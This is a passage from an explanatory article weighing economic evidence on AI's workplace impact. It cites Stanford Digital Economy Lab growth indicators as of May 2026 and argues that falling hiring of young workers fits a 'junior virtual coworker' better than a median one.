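Broader statistics show even less. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 signs of explosive economic growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two, the share of income going to owners of capital rather than to workers, was rising long before language models. Productivity growth, which should rise if AI does a lot of useful work, was no different from recent years. But the median-coworker claim requires a far smaller change than explosive growth. An AI could match a typical bookkeeper at every task and still have almost no effect on national productivity until many firms used it.

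The decline among young workers fits Altman's "junior virtual coworker" better than a median one. If AI could do the median employee's job, one might expect mid-career workers to lose work too. In the Stanford data, there are only muted signs of the pattern among workers up to age 34, and it disappears at older ages. But firms usually find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, and a hiring freeze affects young workers first, whatever AI can do. The accountant's employer might keep her but not hire a junior to match invoices, either because an agent had matched them well for a year or because he had read that one soon would.
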